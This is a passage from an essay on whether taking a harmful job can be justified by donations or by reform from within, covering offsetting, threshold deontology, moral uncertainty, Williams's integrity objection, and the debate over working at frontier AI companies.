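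Harm can also be wrong even when there is no other way to do the good. The surgeon in the Transplant case can save the five patients only by killing the young man, and he still may not do it. When the harm is necessary, we have to ask the earlier questions about whether the worker uses her victims and whether they agreed.

Foerster found that moral theories disagree about Jeff. Many consequentialists would tell him to give up meat and donate the $200 as well, because that would be best. Others judge an act by what the person would do otherwise, so they can accept Jeff's plan if he would keep the $200 for himself as a vegetarian. Critics object that this lets people use their own selfishness as an excuse. The same objection applies to a worker in a harmful job who says that she would donate nothing from a harmless one. Kantians hold that we must never treat a person merely as a means, even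 if we later help somebody else.

Foerster was more sympathetic to the idea that a good deed can make up for the blame a person deserves. He thought that someone who donates a kidney to a stranger, partly out of concern for others, might end up no worse a person overall despite having eaten meat. Eating meat could still be wrong, just as a worker might deserve admiration for her donations and still be wrong to keep her job.

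### Whether anyone could offset a killing

Hardly anyone thinks Marvin could make his arson permissible by giving more to fire safety. Scott Alexander, in *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017), agreed with Amanda Askell that people can offset carbon emissions but not the destruction of a city. In his view, good deeds can make up for an act that only makes the world worse, such as emitting carbon, but not for one that breaks a moral rule.

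John and colleagues argued that any line between harms a donation can offset and harms it can't would be arbitrary. Suppose that a $10,000 donation to a workplace-safety group could offset breaking a colleague's arm. It would be arbitrary to say that even millions of dollars could not offset breaking it very slightly more brutally. But if a large enough donation can always offset a slightly worse act, then a series of small steps leads to the conclusion that a donation can offset murder. They therefore rejected the starting assumption and concluded that no donation to other people makes a wrongful harm permissible, however small the harm.

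The argument resembles the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. Few people conclude that heaps don't exist, and someone who thinks offsetting works for small wrongs can similarly say that the boundary is vague. The better reason to reject Marvin's excuse is that his victims had a right not to be killed and gain nothing from what he gives to others. This also applies, with less force, to the colleague's arm.

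So a donation cancels a worker's harm only if it protects the people her work endangers, in time and by at least as much as she endangers them, and only if she did not already owe it to them. Nadia could meet these conditions by giving effective masks to everyone who will breathe the solvent she sells, unless her job already required her to supply them. The wheat speculator cannot know which families her trades will hurt, but she might still meet the conditions if she paid for food aid that lowered the risk of hunger for everyone whose risk her trading raised. If Nadia instead pays to treat customers who are already ill, she compensates them, but this does not entitle her to injure more customers next year. Her malaria nets are a separate good deed that counts towards her net good and may be part of a case for taking the job, but it does not cancel the harm to her customers.

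## How large the benefit must be, and what uncertainty adds

Donations that do not cancel a harm may still justify it if they do enough good. Almost everyone thinks you may lie to an axe murderer who asks where your family is, although lying is usually wrong. Much worse acts might be right when more is at stake. 80,000 Hours expects most people to agree that you should kill one person if that is the only way to save 100,000, even if you could not bring yourself to do it. Most of the same people think that the surgeon may not kill one patient to save five. They seem to believe that a normally forbidden harm becomes permissible above some threshold ratio of benefit to harm.

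### Rules that give way

Deontologists are non-consequentialists who believe in moral rules, such as the rule against killing, that hold even when breaking them would lead to a better outcome. Some think it is always wrong to break these rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Threshold deontologists think the rules hold only until obeying them would be disastrous. In *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Larry Alexander, a critic of this view, summarised it as holding that you may not torture an innocent person to save two or three others from death, but that torture becomes permissible or even obligatory if it would save enough people.

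In the simplest version, the same level of disaster overrides every rule. In the sliding-scale version, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. The sliding scale suits career choice better, because harmful jobs range from exaggerating in advertisements to arming a dictator. If the threshold were a thousand lives for every rule, a salesman could not tell a small lie even if the money it earned would save 900 people.

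Critics object that a threshold view protects people only until enough others need them as a resource. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, answered with two cases. Janik can stop a bomb from killing 10,001 people only by killing an innocent bystander who has the detonator inside him. Claudia, a wealthy entrepreneur, can save 10,000 people by giving a charity a million dollars that she will hardly miss. Each saves a net 10,000 lives, and Johnson supposes that each is right to do so. But Claudia may be proud and excited, whereas we would worry about Janik if he felt the same. Johnson thinks the rule against killing still applies to Janik after he has rightly broken it, in that he should feel "tragic-remorse", a kind of remorse for an act that was nevertheless right, and that people in his position often owe reparations.

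Johnson also argued that respect for persons supports the threshold as well as the rule. To respect people, you have to take them into account when your choice affects them. If no number of deaths could change Janik's decision, he would not be taking the 10,001 into account. This is a good argument that a threshold exists, but it does not show where the threshold is. It also suggests that someone who is right to take a harmful job should try to compensate the people it hurts, and should not feel as pleased about her donations as Claudia does.

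### The charge that any threshold is arbitrary

In *Deontology and the Arbitrary* (1992), Anthony Ellis argued that nobody could say where the threshold is. He imagined terrorists who will kill their hostages unless you murder somebody. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one hostage, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400, which saves everyone on a hijacked plane. A threshold deontologist thinks Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right, so the murder must become right somewhere between them. Thomas Nagel offered fifty deaths as an example of a threshold, but he could as easily have chosen forty or sixty. Ellis thought the difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary, as any such number would be.

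Ellis thought it was bluff to reply that a wise person can judge each case without a formula, because judgement needs a basis. He contrasted murder with speeding to get a heart-attack patient to hospital. People may disagree about how fast the driver may go, but they know what to compare, since speed limits exist to protect lives and the driver is trying to save one. Deontologists think murder is wrong in itself, not because of its consequences, so it is unclear how they can weigh its wrongness against consequences.

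A more popular reply is that the threshold is vague, like the number of grains needed to make a heap of sand. Ellis accepted that an act might become less wrong by degrees, but he thought placing the change between 50 and 60 lives was just as arbitrary as placing it between 7 and 20. People's rough agreement settles where red turns into orange, but agreement can't settle a moral question, because a whole society can be wrong.

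Ellis was right that nobody has derived a threshold from first principles. But consequentialists face a similar difficulty when they compare unlike things, such as a pensioner's lost savings and a year of healthy life, and few people conclude that these comparisons are meaningless. Most people are also more confident about Act 1 and Act 400 than about the principle that every moral boundary needs an explanation. Ellis wanted to keep the middle ground too. He suggested treating moral requirements more like laws, whose aims indicate a reasonable range within which lawmakers can pick a point arbitrarily.

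Zamir and Medina, in *Law, Economics, and Morality*, proposed making thresholds more rigorous by writing them as mathematical functions. A simple function would permit an act if its benefit is more than k times its harm. Another might also require some minimum benefit, to rule out breaking a promise for a trivial gain. Writing a threshold this way makes a person's commitments exact, but somebody still has to choose k.

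Thresholds can also have strange results. Suppose killing an innocent person would save one life too few to meet the threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Alexander's objection that you could drag one more person into danger, which would make it permissible to kill the innocent person and save everyone else. The sliding-scale version may also give exactly the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to harms the agent causes. Many deontologists would be unhappy with that result, but it is useful for someone choosing a job, because a single number, k, can then represent how heavily a moral view weighs the harm she would do.

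### The ratios and the test

80,000 Hours suggests that a benefit about 100 times as large as the harm may be enough to justify breaking a serious moral rule. It thinks people with more consequentialist views might accept a ratio of 10, and people with more deontological views might demand over 1,000. If the harm is a side effect, a benefit two to five times as large may be enough. It calls the ratio of 100 its "rough impression of the literature" and does not derive any of these ratios from an argument. The ratios also apply only if the worker knows how large the harm and the benefit will be.

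There is some evidence that philosophers judge a death caused as a side effect differently from one used as a means. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports the answers of 1,785 philosophers to its 2020 survey. 63 per cent favoured turning a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, and 13 per cent opposed it. When saving the five meant pushing a man off a bridge, 22 per cent favoured pushing him and 56 per cent opposed it. Both cases involve five lives saved for one lost, a ratio that a majority accepted when the death was a side effect and a majority rejected when it was the means. The survey had no question about how many lives would justify pushing the man.

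80,000 Hours divides jobs into four scenarios, using a worker who donates part of her salary as the example:

| Scenario | Effect of the work | Effect of the donations | Should she take the job? | Similar case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net harm | Large harm, impermissible | Small benefit | No | Killing three people to save one |
| Net benefit, but arguably impermissible | Small harm that breaks a moral rule | Large benefit | No | Killing one person for organs that save five |
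| Net benefit, permissible | Small harm, permissible | Large benefit | Maybe, depending on her other options | Lying to save three lives |
| No real harm | Benefit | Benefit | Maybe, depending on her other options | Saving three lives when she could have saved four |

The difficulty is to tell jobs that are like harvesting organs from jobs that are like lying to save lives. For this, 80,000 Hours offers a test with three steps:

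1. Do the total benefits exceed the harms, including hidden ones? If not, refuse the job.
2. Can you be highly confident that the benefits, compared with what would otherwise happen, are 100 times the harms (or 10 to 1,000 times, depending on your moral view)? If so, they plausibly outweigh the moral objections.
3. If the ratio is between 1 and 100, would you be harming people as a means, or harming people who do not consent? Is anyone exploited, or is the arrangement unjust? If the answer to any of these is yes, it is probably best to refuse.

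Nadia, the sales manager at the solvent firm, would save 100 healthy life-years a year through her donations. Her extra sales and her bad example would take away 16, so the benefit would be just over six times the harm. She passes the first step but falls far short at the second. She also fails the third, because the customers do not know that the solvent damages their lungs and so have not consented. She could take the job if all of them understood and freely accepted the risk, and if the job was not unjust in some other way.

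The result can depend on how Nadia counts the harm. Barry and Cullity would give her no credit for keeping out the other applicant, whose sales would have cost 24 healthy life-years. The harm is then 40 healthy life-years, and the ratio of benefit to harm is only 2.5. The third step also has a gap. Read literally, it allows a job whose benefits are 1.1 times its harms, as long as nobody is used, exploited or harmed without consent. Elsewhere 80,000 Hours asks for benefits two to five times the harms even when the harm is a side effect, so it makes sense to apply both requirements.

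### Reasons for refusing by default

80,000 Hours expects very few seriously harmful jobs to be justified, and its default rule is to refuse them even if they seem to do more good than harm. It applies the same rule to acts within a job, such as committing fraud to fund donations, hiding bad news about a charity from its donors, or covering up misconduct by someone who does important work. It also lists jobs it guesses are too harmful, including factory farming, forest clearing and fundraising for a charity that is less effective than average, but warns that it has not researched the list thoroughly.

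The organisation gives five reasons for the default rule: the job may violate rights, it may do hidden harm, its benefits are probably smaller than they look, the worker may be wrong about morality, and there are usually better jobs. It believes the rule is right even if only consequences matter. An appeal to rights will not persuade a strict consequentialist, but some of the other reasons might.

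She should care about hidden harms if they are large enough. Someone who joins a hated industry may find it harder to do good later, and if she belongs to a movement such as environmentalism, she may damage its reputation. But this is a reason to avoid jobs that people think are harmful, whether or not they are. It also matters little for an employee who is unknown outside the firm.

Work can also change a person's character. 80,000 Hours expects people who break moral norms at work, or spend all day with colleagues who do, to become less likely to act well. For Nadia, the main danger is that she will stop donating. She does a net good of 84 healthy life-years in a year when she donates and a net harm of 16 in a year when she doesn't, so donating in one year out of six is enough to do slightly more good than harm. But she could instead take the harmless job and give $8,000 a year, which is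 worth about 73 healthy life-years. If the solvent job led her to stop donating four years before the end of a thirty-year career, she would have done more good in the harmless one.

A job that feels harmful every day can be demoralising, and 80,000 Hours thinks it raises the risk of burnout. Career prospects may suffer too, because industries with a bad reputation often shrink. Earnings in investment banking, for example, fell significantly after governments tightened regulation in response to the financial crisis. People in such industries also meet fewer colleagues who want to do good. A consequentialist would count these drawbacks against the job, but she would also count them against a harmless job that was boring or in decline.

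80,000 Hours does not measure these hidden harms, but argues that they probably offset any indirect benefits and that common-sense moral intuitions often contain non-obvious insights. A strict consequentialist could accept an intuition as evidence, but she would still want to know how large the harms are. To cancel out Nadia's net good, the hidden harms would have to destroy another 84 healthy life-years every year, more than five times the harm already counted.

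She would find it more persuasive that a good alternative is often available. Someone considering marketing financial products deceptively could try venture capital instead, which also pays very well. Because Nadia could take the harmless job instead, only about 27 of the healthy life-years she would save each year depend on working for the solvent firm, so the ratio of benefit to harm falls from over six to 1.7. It is unclear how often people have such an alternative. 80,000 Hours guesses that sharp trade-offs are uncommon, while MacAskill's Strong Claim relied on controversial jobs paying more than innocuous ones.

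### Not knowing which moral view is right

Even someone who finds consequentialism convincing should probably have some doubt about it, since philosophers disagree so much. In the PhilPapers survey, 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, 32 per cent deontology, and 37 per cent virtue ethics, which judges acts by what a person of good character would do. Some respondents chose more than one view. The shares who chose only consequentialism, only deontology or only virtue ethics were 21, 20 and 25 per cent.

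80,000 Hours argues that, given this uncertainty, it is morally safest to avoid seriously harmful careers as long as other options do a lot of good. We can make the argument precise by averaging the importance that different views give to a harm. Suppose that on one view harm and benefit count equally, and on the other harm counts k times as much. If a person's credence in the second view, meaning how likely she thinks it is to be true, is p, the average weight of harm is:

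(1 − p) × 1 + p × k = 1 + p(k − 1)

This is also the ratio of benefit to harm that she should require. If p is 0.5 and k is 100, the ratio is 50.5. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of consequentialism still needs a ratio of 10.9. Extreme views strongly affect the result. A credence of only 0.05 in a view with a k of 1,000 gives a ratio of about 51, much the same as a credence of 0.5 in a view with a k of 100. An absolutist, who would never allow the harm, has an infinite k, so even the slightest credence in absolutism would rule the job out.

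The argument does not affect a consequentialist who has no doubts, because her p is zero and the required ratio is therefore one. 80,000 Hours replies that nobody should be completely certain about questions this hard. It adds that even she has a practical reason to do things that look good from many moral points of view, because people who think her work is unethical will be less willing to cooperate with her.

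The more serious problem is how to compare the views. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, warned against moving directly from moral uncertainty to practical conclusions, partly because there are several reasonable ways to compare what is at stake on different theories. The formula assumes that both views give a benefit the same importance, and that one of them makes a harm 100 times worse. But we could equally assume that both give the harm the same importance, and that one of them gives a benefit only a hundredth as much. That view would still require a ratio of 100 to 1. For someone who is unsure, however, the required ratio would now be:

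1 / (1 − p + p/k)

If p is 0.5 and k is 100, the ratio is about 2. The same doubts about morality can therefore support a ratio of 50 or 2, depending on the choice of scale, which neither theory determines.

A person could also divide her credence between the two scales. If she thinks they are equally likely, the average weight is about 0.75 for a benefit and 25.75 for a harm, so the required ratio is 34. MacAskill found it somewhat plausible that the scale with the higher stakes would dominate in this way, but thought it depended on how likely she thinks that scale is. If she gives that scale only a 1 per cent chance, the ratio drops to about 3. Moral uncertainty is a reason to require more than a bare surplus of good over harm, but it does not support any particular figure.

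A worker may also be sure of a moral rule without knowing whether her job breaks it. Nadia might wonder whether her customers count as consenting if the warning is in small print. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney discussed the common proposal that a person may act if she thinks the probability that she would be breaking a rule is below a certain level. He objected that the choice of level seems arbitrary, much as Ellis had objected to choosing a number of lives.

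### Estimates that are probably too high

Nobody knows a job's true ratio of benefit to harm, and an unusually good estimate is probably too high. Every estimate reflects both the job and the errors of the person making it, so someone who compares twenty jobs and picks the one with the best estimated ratio has probably picked one where the errors were in its favour. This is regression to the mean, which also explains why the student with the top mark in one exam usually does a little worse in the next.

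To correct for it, we can move the estimate towards what we would have expected before studying the job:

corrected ratio = prior + reliability × (estimate − prior)

The prior is the ratio we would expect from a typical job of this kind. Reliability is the share of the variation between estimates that comes from real differences between the jobs. Suppose the estimate is 10, the prior is 1 and the reliability is 0.3. The corrected ratio is then 1 + 0.3 × (10 − 1), or 3.7. The job no longer reaches even the lowest of 80,000 Hours' general thresholds, though it might still be acceptable if the harm is a side effect. With the same prior and reliability, a job would need an estimated ratio of 331 for its corrected ratio to reach 100. The 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how reliable such estimates are.

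With a prior of 1, this correction can never turn an apparent net benefit into a net harm, so a strict consequentialist would still take the job if she had nothing better. A lower prior can change her decision. 80,000 Hours thinks that people who have done harm for the greater good have a terrible record and include many of the worst people in history. If that record leads her to set the prior at 0.2, an estimate of 2 shrinks to 0.74, and she should expect the job to do more harm than good. Her consequentialism gives her no reason to resist this argument, because it concerns only what the consequences will be.

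Self-interest makes these errors worse because it pushes them in one direction. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Legality as a Career Harm Assessment Heuristic*, argues that people tend to underestimate the harm they do and overestimate the good, and should therefore require more than a positive total. Suppose a job's benefits and harms are both 30 healthy life-years. An applicant who overestimates the benefits by half and underestimates the harms by a third will expect 45 life-years of benefit and 20 of harm, a ratio of 2.25, which may seem good enough if the harm is a side effect.

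Harmful jobs give people strong motives to make such mistakes. The applicant usually keeps most of a large salary and may also gain status, while the people she would hurt never see her calculations. 80,000 Hours recommends special caution when a person stands to gain money, influence or status. Sophie would live on $50,000 a year in either job, so she has less reason than most to deceive herself, but few people give away everything extra they earn.

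The forum post suggests a rule that avoids most of the arithmetic: applicants should turn down any job that breaks the law, or that lawmakers would ban if the public understood what it really involved. The second condition is needed because laws can lag behind the facts. The post's examples are research on which viruses could cause pandemics and the creation of very powerful AI systems, both of which its author expects people would ban if they understood the risks. The rule has exceptions, since some laws are wrong and some bans would also stop useful work. Its advantage is that lawmakers do not share the applicant's interest in her salary. But she still has to guess what a well-informed public would prohibit, and her own interests may influence the guess.

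Caution can also lead to deaths. If Nadia chooses the harmless job, she donates $3,000 less each year, or $90,000 less over thirty years. At $5,500 per life saved, that money would have saved about 16 children, giving them some 820 healthy life-years. Turning down the job at the solvent firm prevents the loss of 480 healthy life-years. If her estimates are right, her caution does more harm than good. It does more good than harm if her estimate of the benefit is at least 1.75 times the true figure.

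Someone who is unsure about morality should worry about these children too, because on some views it is seriously wrong not to save them. MacAskill noted that the small extra expense of a cautious choice can add up to the cost of saving a life. If a strict vegetarian diet cost an extra $1.53 a week, the total over 40 years would be about $3,200, which GiveWell estimated in 2016 was the cost of doing as much good as saving a life. A person who pays a little more to avoid each possible wrong may let someone die whom she could have saved.

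A requirement of 100 to 1 is especially hard to justify if the estimates are good. It would rule out a job with a true ratio of 50, giving up 50 healthy life-years of benefit to avoid losing one. Its defenders can reply that jobs rarely do as much good as people hope. With a prior of 1 and a reliability of 0.3, an estimate of 50 shrinks to about 16, but with a reliability of 0.9 it shrinks only to about 45. So someone who has studied a particular job closely, and asked people with nothing to gain to check her figures, needs less of a safety margin than someone relying on a rough guess about an industry.

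## Integrity, and working inside a harmful organisation to make it better

Some people would turn down a harmful job even if they trusted the estimates that it does more good than harm, because they could not do it with integrity, that is, while living by their deepest moral commitments. This objection concerns the worker, whereas objections about rights or consent concern the people the work hurts.

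### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known case of this kind comes from Bernard Williams's *Against Utilitarianism*. George has just taken a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. Poor health limits the jobs he could do. His wife has to work instead, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that the job will go to a rival with no such scruples, who will probably push the research harder than George would.

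Suppose each year of George's research would eventually take 20 healthy life-years from other people, and each year of the rival's would take 50. Taking the job then has a net good of 30 healthy life-years a year (−20 + 50), even if George donates nothing. A utilitarian would tell him to accept and think the answer obvious, but Williams expected many readers to wonder whether it could possibly be right.

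His argument, in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), begins with what he called negative responsibility. Utilitarians hold people responsible for the bad outcomes they knowingly fail to prevent, so they would hold George responsible for the extra weapons his rival develops if George refuses. Williams objected that this ignores the rival's own intentions, since George's refusal gives the rival an opportunity but does not make him take it.

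Williams then argued that nobody becomes happy by pursuing happiness alone. People need other things to care about, and some of these become commitments that shape a whole life. One of his examples was the abolition of chemical and biological warfare. A utilitarian can be glad that George has such a commitment, but will weigh the satisfaction it gives him against everyone else's, and will tell him to set it aside if that would produce more satisfaction overall. The total depends on what other people want to do, so the more eagerly the rival would develop weapons, the stronger George's reason to develop them himself. Williams thought it absurd to demand this of someone who has built his life around the opposite aim.

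How integrity affects the decision depends on how we understand it. It could matter only because violating it makes the worker miserable. If George's misery in the laboratory is as bad as losing half a healthy life-year every year, his net good falls from 30 to 29.5, and he should still accept. Williams argued that a consistent utilitarian should not count even this much. If accepting is right, George's guilt rests on a mistake, and counting mistaken feelings leads to ugly results. In a society where most citizens cannot bear the sight of a harmless minority, their distress could justify removing that minority. But irrational feelings still seem to count, since an irrational fear of flying makes a flight worse. Even so, misery cannot be the whole objection to accepting the job, because a pill that stopped George minding the work would then remove the objection.

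Integrity could also be a separate reason against taking the job, even if George would be perfectly content there. MacAskill understood the objection this way. Other reasons could outweigh integrity, as they can outweigh a promise. But people can be deeply committed to terrible things. On this view, a committed racist would have a reason of integrity to refuse a job resettling refugees, yet most people would say he has no good reason at all. George's commitment seems to deserve respect partly because he is right about chemical weapons, so his reason to refuse may come mostly from the wrongness of the weapons.

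Williams's own point seems to have been that people cannot treat their deepest projects as mere inputs to a sum. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains that someone who thought their own commitments no more important than anyone else's would not really have commitments. Because the objection is to deciding by such sums, a utilitarian cannot meet it by giving George's integrity a larger number. This is also why Williams could criticise the utilitarian's reasoning about Jim while accepting that Jim should probably shoot.

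This is the most interesting version, but it gives George little guidance. It implies that the total does not settle the matter but leaves open what does. The people the weapons might kill would also care much more about how many weapons there are than about how George decided.

### Whether Engels answers Williams

MacAskill accepted for the sake of argument that George should refuse, but thought that most people considering controversial careers are not like George. Many have no deep commitment against petrochemicals or finance. A climate campaigner who could not bear to work for an oil company might feel no such conflict in management consultancy. Students often have few settled commitments when they choose a career.

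This reply is true of many people, but it has the odd consequence that, if integrity is the only objection to a job, people who have never cared about the harm it does have the least reason to refuse it. Even a student without settled commitments will also have to live with the ones the job helps to form.

MacAskill also replied that some commitments rest on a mistake. Suppose the campaigner dislikes oil companies only because she cares about people and the environment. If she could do more for both by working for an oil company and donating her salary, her dislike is misdirected, and integrity requires her to revise it. This reply works if she is committed to a result, but some people are committed to not doing a certain thing themselves. A pacifist who refuses to fight is not mistaken about the facts, even if one more soldier would shorten the war. George may want there to be fewer chemical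 weapons, or he may want never to make them, and only the first aim gives him a reason to take the job.

MacAskill's real-life example was Friedrich Engels, a communist who worked in a capitalist firm, and hated it, to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. MacAskill thought Engels showed more integrity by taking the job than he would have by refusing it, and that anyone who objects to such jobs on grounds of integrity has to explain why.

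Williams could explain Engels's choice quite easily. Engels took the job to advance communism, the cause he cared about most. Nobody asked him to give up that cause because other people's projects outweighed it. His situation would have been closer to George's if an impartial adviser had told him to stop supporting Marx and give the money to a hospital, where it would do more good. Engels also wanted to end a whole economic system, which he could not do just by keeping out of it. George objects to a particular kind of work, which he can avoid by declining the post.

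So Engels's example shows that a person of integrity can work for what they oppose, but it does not answer Williams's argument. Engels is a good model for a campaigner who would spend a salary from an oil company on fighting climate change, but a poorer one if she would spend it on mosquito nets, unless her deepest commitment was always to help people in whatever way did the most good.

### A fair share of good

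If work is part of who a person is, this may also limit how much good they have to do through it. In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, Cholbi argued against what he called the maximalist view, that people must choose the work that does the most good overall. He compared choosing a career to choosing whom to marry. In his example, Stella adores Truman and her family and friends long for the wedding, but marrying her would devastate him. Truman does not have to accept her proposal, even if the marriage would make more people happy than unhappy. Cholbi thought careers, like marriages, shape what a person becomes, so people may choose them largely by their own values and interests.

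Cholbi held people to a slightly stricter standard when they choose a particular job within a career. His example is Gina, a biochemist with two offers. A university would pay her to do laboratory research that she enjoys and that might eventually help to treat some unpleasant diseases. A drug company wants her to lobby officials to approve a drug that could prolong the lives of hundreds of premature babies a year. He thought that taking the lobbying job would be admirable, but that Gina only has to do her fair share, meaning what she would have to do if everyone did their part. Fortunate people have larger shares. Those who cannot find a job that covers their share can make up the rest by volunteering or giving to charity.

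Cholbi gave two reasons for this limit. If Gina had to take the lobbying job, she would also have to take the next one like it, and might never get back to research. The company could also hire any of several classmates instead. The second reason does not count against the maximalist view, because a maximalist who considers replaceability would also see little need for Gina to take the job.

The comparison with marriage also has limits, since Truman's refusal disappoints people, while a refusal to do life-saving work may result in deaths. Cholbi considered it an advantage of his view that a person's share does not grow when others fail to do theirs. But if two strangers pass a pond where two children are drowning, and one stranger walks away, the other can hardly save one child and leave the second on the grounds that she has done her share.

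Cholbi ruled out work that kills, swindles or significantly harms people, and gave developing deadlier germs for warfare as an example. But on his view, Nadia does not have to join the solvent firm just because its total is slightly higher than that of the harmless job. MacAskill could agree, because he ranked careers without claiming that anyone must take the best one.

### What Schindler's case permits

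George would do good in his job only by doing less harm than his rival would. Oskar Schindler also did less harm, by running his arms factories inefficiently, and he used the proceeds to save 1,200 Jews. Accounts of his life describe him as an opportunist and a womaniser, but MacAskill noted that even a determinedly unromantic biography ranks him among the most remarkable rescuers of the Holocaust. MacAskill added that we would think Schindler right to stay even if he could have escaped and saved a much smaller number.

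80,000 Hours treats Schindler's case as an emergency, in which a person may do significant harm to achieve a greater good. Schindler saved about 1,200 people, so under its ratio of 100 to 1, his work would have been acceptable only if his ammunition killed at most 12. Few people would condemn him if it had killed 20, especially as another manager would have supplied the army with more ammunition.

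His situation was exceptional in several ways. Neither the law nor public opinion could have saved the people he protected. They worked in his factories, so he could see that they were still alive. He controlled those factories and could decide how badly to run them. A machine operator on the same production line could have done very little. The manager of an arms factory in peacetime has other ways to object, such as resigning or campaigning for stricter export laws. That manager may also have to wait decades to learn whether staying did any good.

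Someone who wants to reduce harm from within needs enough discretion to do the work less harmfully, or enough influence to change what other people do. They also have to be willing to leave, because otherwise the employer can ignore their objections and keep their labour.

### Farms, government agencies and AI companies

Whether a reformer's job in factory farming does more good than harm can depend on her chance of success. Suppose Ruth joins a company that keeps two million hens. She thinks she has a 5 per cent chance of persuading it to adopt standards that would reduce each hen's suffering by a tenth. The expected benefit each year is the same as sparing 10,000 hens all their suffering (0.05 × 0.1 × 2,000,000). If her ordinary work helps the company to keep another 4,000 hens, she still does more good than harm. But if her real chance is 1 per cent, the benefit falls to 2,000 hens and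 she does more harm than good. The benefit and harm are equal at 2 per cent, and she is unlikely to know whether her real chance is above or below that.

80,000 Hours considers a more limited plan, in which someone works on a factory farm for a year to publicise the conditions or to develop better welfare standards for the whole industry. It thinks the benefits could plausibly be 100 times the harms, and that the plan is easier to justify if the person's own job does not directly hurt the animals. It still advises caution and consulting people outside the industry. An undercover worker who intends to publish what she sees needs little influence over the company and has a natural date for leaving, so her plan is sounder than Ruth's. But she may not last the year, as MacAskill pointed out that an animal rights activist might find an abattoir so repulsive that she had to quit.

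Reformers can also put pressure on farms from outside. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalled an early project at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, in which he studied the effects of campaigns it had funded to make companies switch to cage-free eggs. The size of the numbers astonished him. Anyone considering joining a farming company to improve it should compare that plan with joining such a campaign.

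Much of a government agency's work may be valuable even when its leaders are doing harm. Philosophy Talk's *Harmful Jobs, Net Impact* gives the example of a law graduate offered a job at the US Environmental Protection Agency while its head, Scott Pruitt, is trying to roll back environmental rules. If she enforces the rules that remain, she may do a lot of good, and the agency's next head may want more rules. If her job is to draft the repeals, she will have little discretion, and would probably do more good at an organisation that challenges them in court.

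80,000 Hours thinks nobody in national security work can guarantee that they will never do harm, perhaps very serious harm, but that some people in it can also prevent a great deal. An official has a duty to protect one country, possibly at the expense of others. 80,000 Hours thinks such a career may be justified if it makes enough progress on a very large risk and there is no better option. But secrecy weakens the usual safeguards, because an official often cannot describe a doubtful operation to friends outside the service or explain in public why she resigned.

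Many people who work at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI systems, believe that such systems could cause human extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in 2024) says that jobs in safety research, security and some kinds of policy can reduce the danger even at a company that increases it overall. It recommends avoiding most other roles unless the applicant greatly trusts the company's leaders. The philosopher Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help Anthropic, one of these companies, design the character of its AI model, Claude. He put the chance that this technology will destroy humanity's future at 10 per cent or more, and thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk. But he expected Anthropic to do more good than harm, because a leading company is unusually well placed to set standards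 for testing, share evidence of danger and support regulation. He also thought his own work there could be right even if the company did net harm.

Rogero (2025), in *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, always advises people not to join AI companies. He argues that the companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman machines closer, and that much of their safety work helps them sell the next model. A new recruit would have to win a position of influence, avoid absorbing the company's outlook, push against its commercial incentives and survive the backlash. Many safety-minded people at OpenAI left. Rogero also thinks it isn't enough to stay and wait for a reason to raise the alarm, because junior staff may never see the crucial information and a whistleblower usually gets only one chance. He would rather potential recruits worked on policy. Jacob Coxon, who had worked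 at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports his view that staff there understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". Carlsmith and his opponents largely agree about the danger, and disagree mainly about how much an insider can do to reduce it.

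Leaving an organisation can also be a form of influence. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon announced his resignation. People probably listened partly because he had worked at Anthropic. But two senior researchers who stayed there also publicly endorsed some of what he said, so employees do not always have to resign to speak publicly.

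### When the job changes the worker

Reform usually takes years, and in that time a job can change the person who took it. A reformer can fail by staying in the job and gradually objecting less, which is harder to notice than a donor whose values change and who may stop giving. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, wrote when he resigned in February 2026 that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

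Money adds to the pressure. 80,000 Hours warns of "golden handcuffs", pay so high that people stay after they think they should go. Carlsmith decided to accept shares in Anthropic, while admitting that putting safety first might then lose him money. Another Anthropic employee, commenting on his post, wrote that shares hardly affected their own decisions, and that status and colleagues' views affected them more. Someone replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. This objection is fair, and it applies equally to the influence of colleagues.

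Such changes are hard to guard against because some are improvements. A worker may come to think better of an employer because she has learned how it operates or because all her friends work there, and she may not be able to tell which. Carlsmith planned to keep talking to people with different views, but he would not promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions. That seems reasonable, since someone who has decided in advance not to change her mind will not notice if she was wrong about the company.

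As a practical safeguard, 80,000 Hours advises workers to keep savings and friends outside the company, so that they do not spend all their time with people whose incomes depend on its success. MacAskill suggested trying a lucrative career for a year or two to see how great the dangers are, joining a group of like-minded people, and spending holidays visiting the projects one's donations support. Reformers could also list what would make them leave before they start, and give the list to someone outside. Employers can also change their commitments. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that Anthropic has removed from its charter a pledge to halt development of its models if it fails to control their risks. An employee who had joined because of that pledge would have had to decide whether to stay, and such a list would have made the decision harder to put off.

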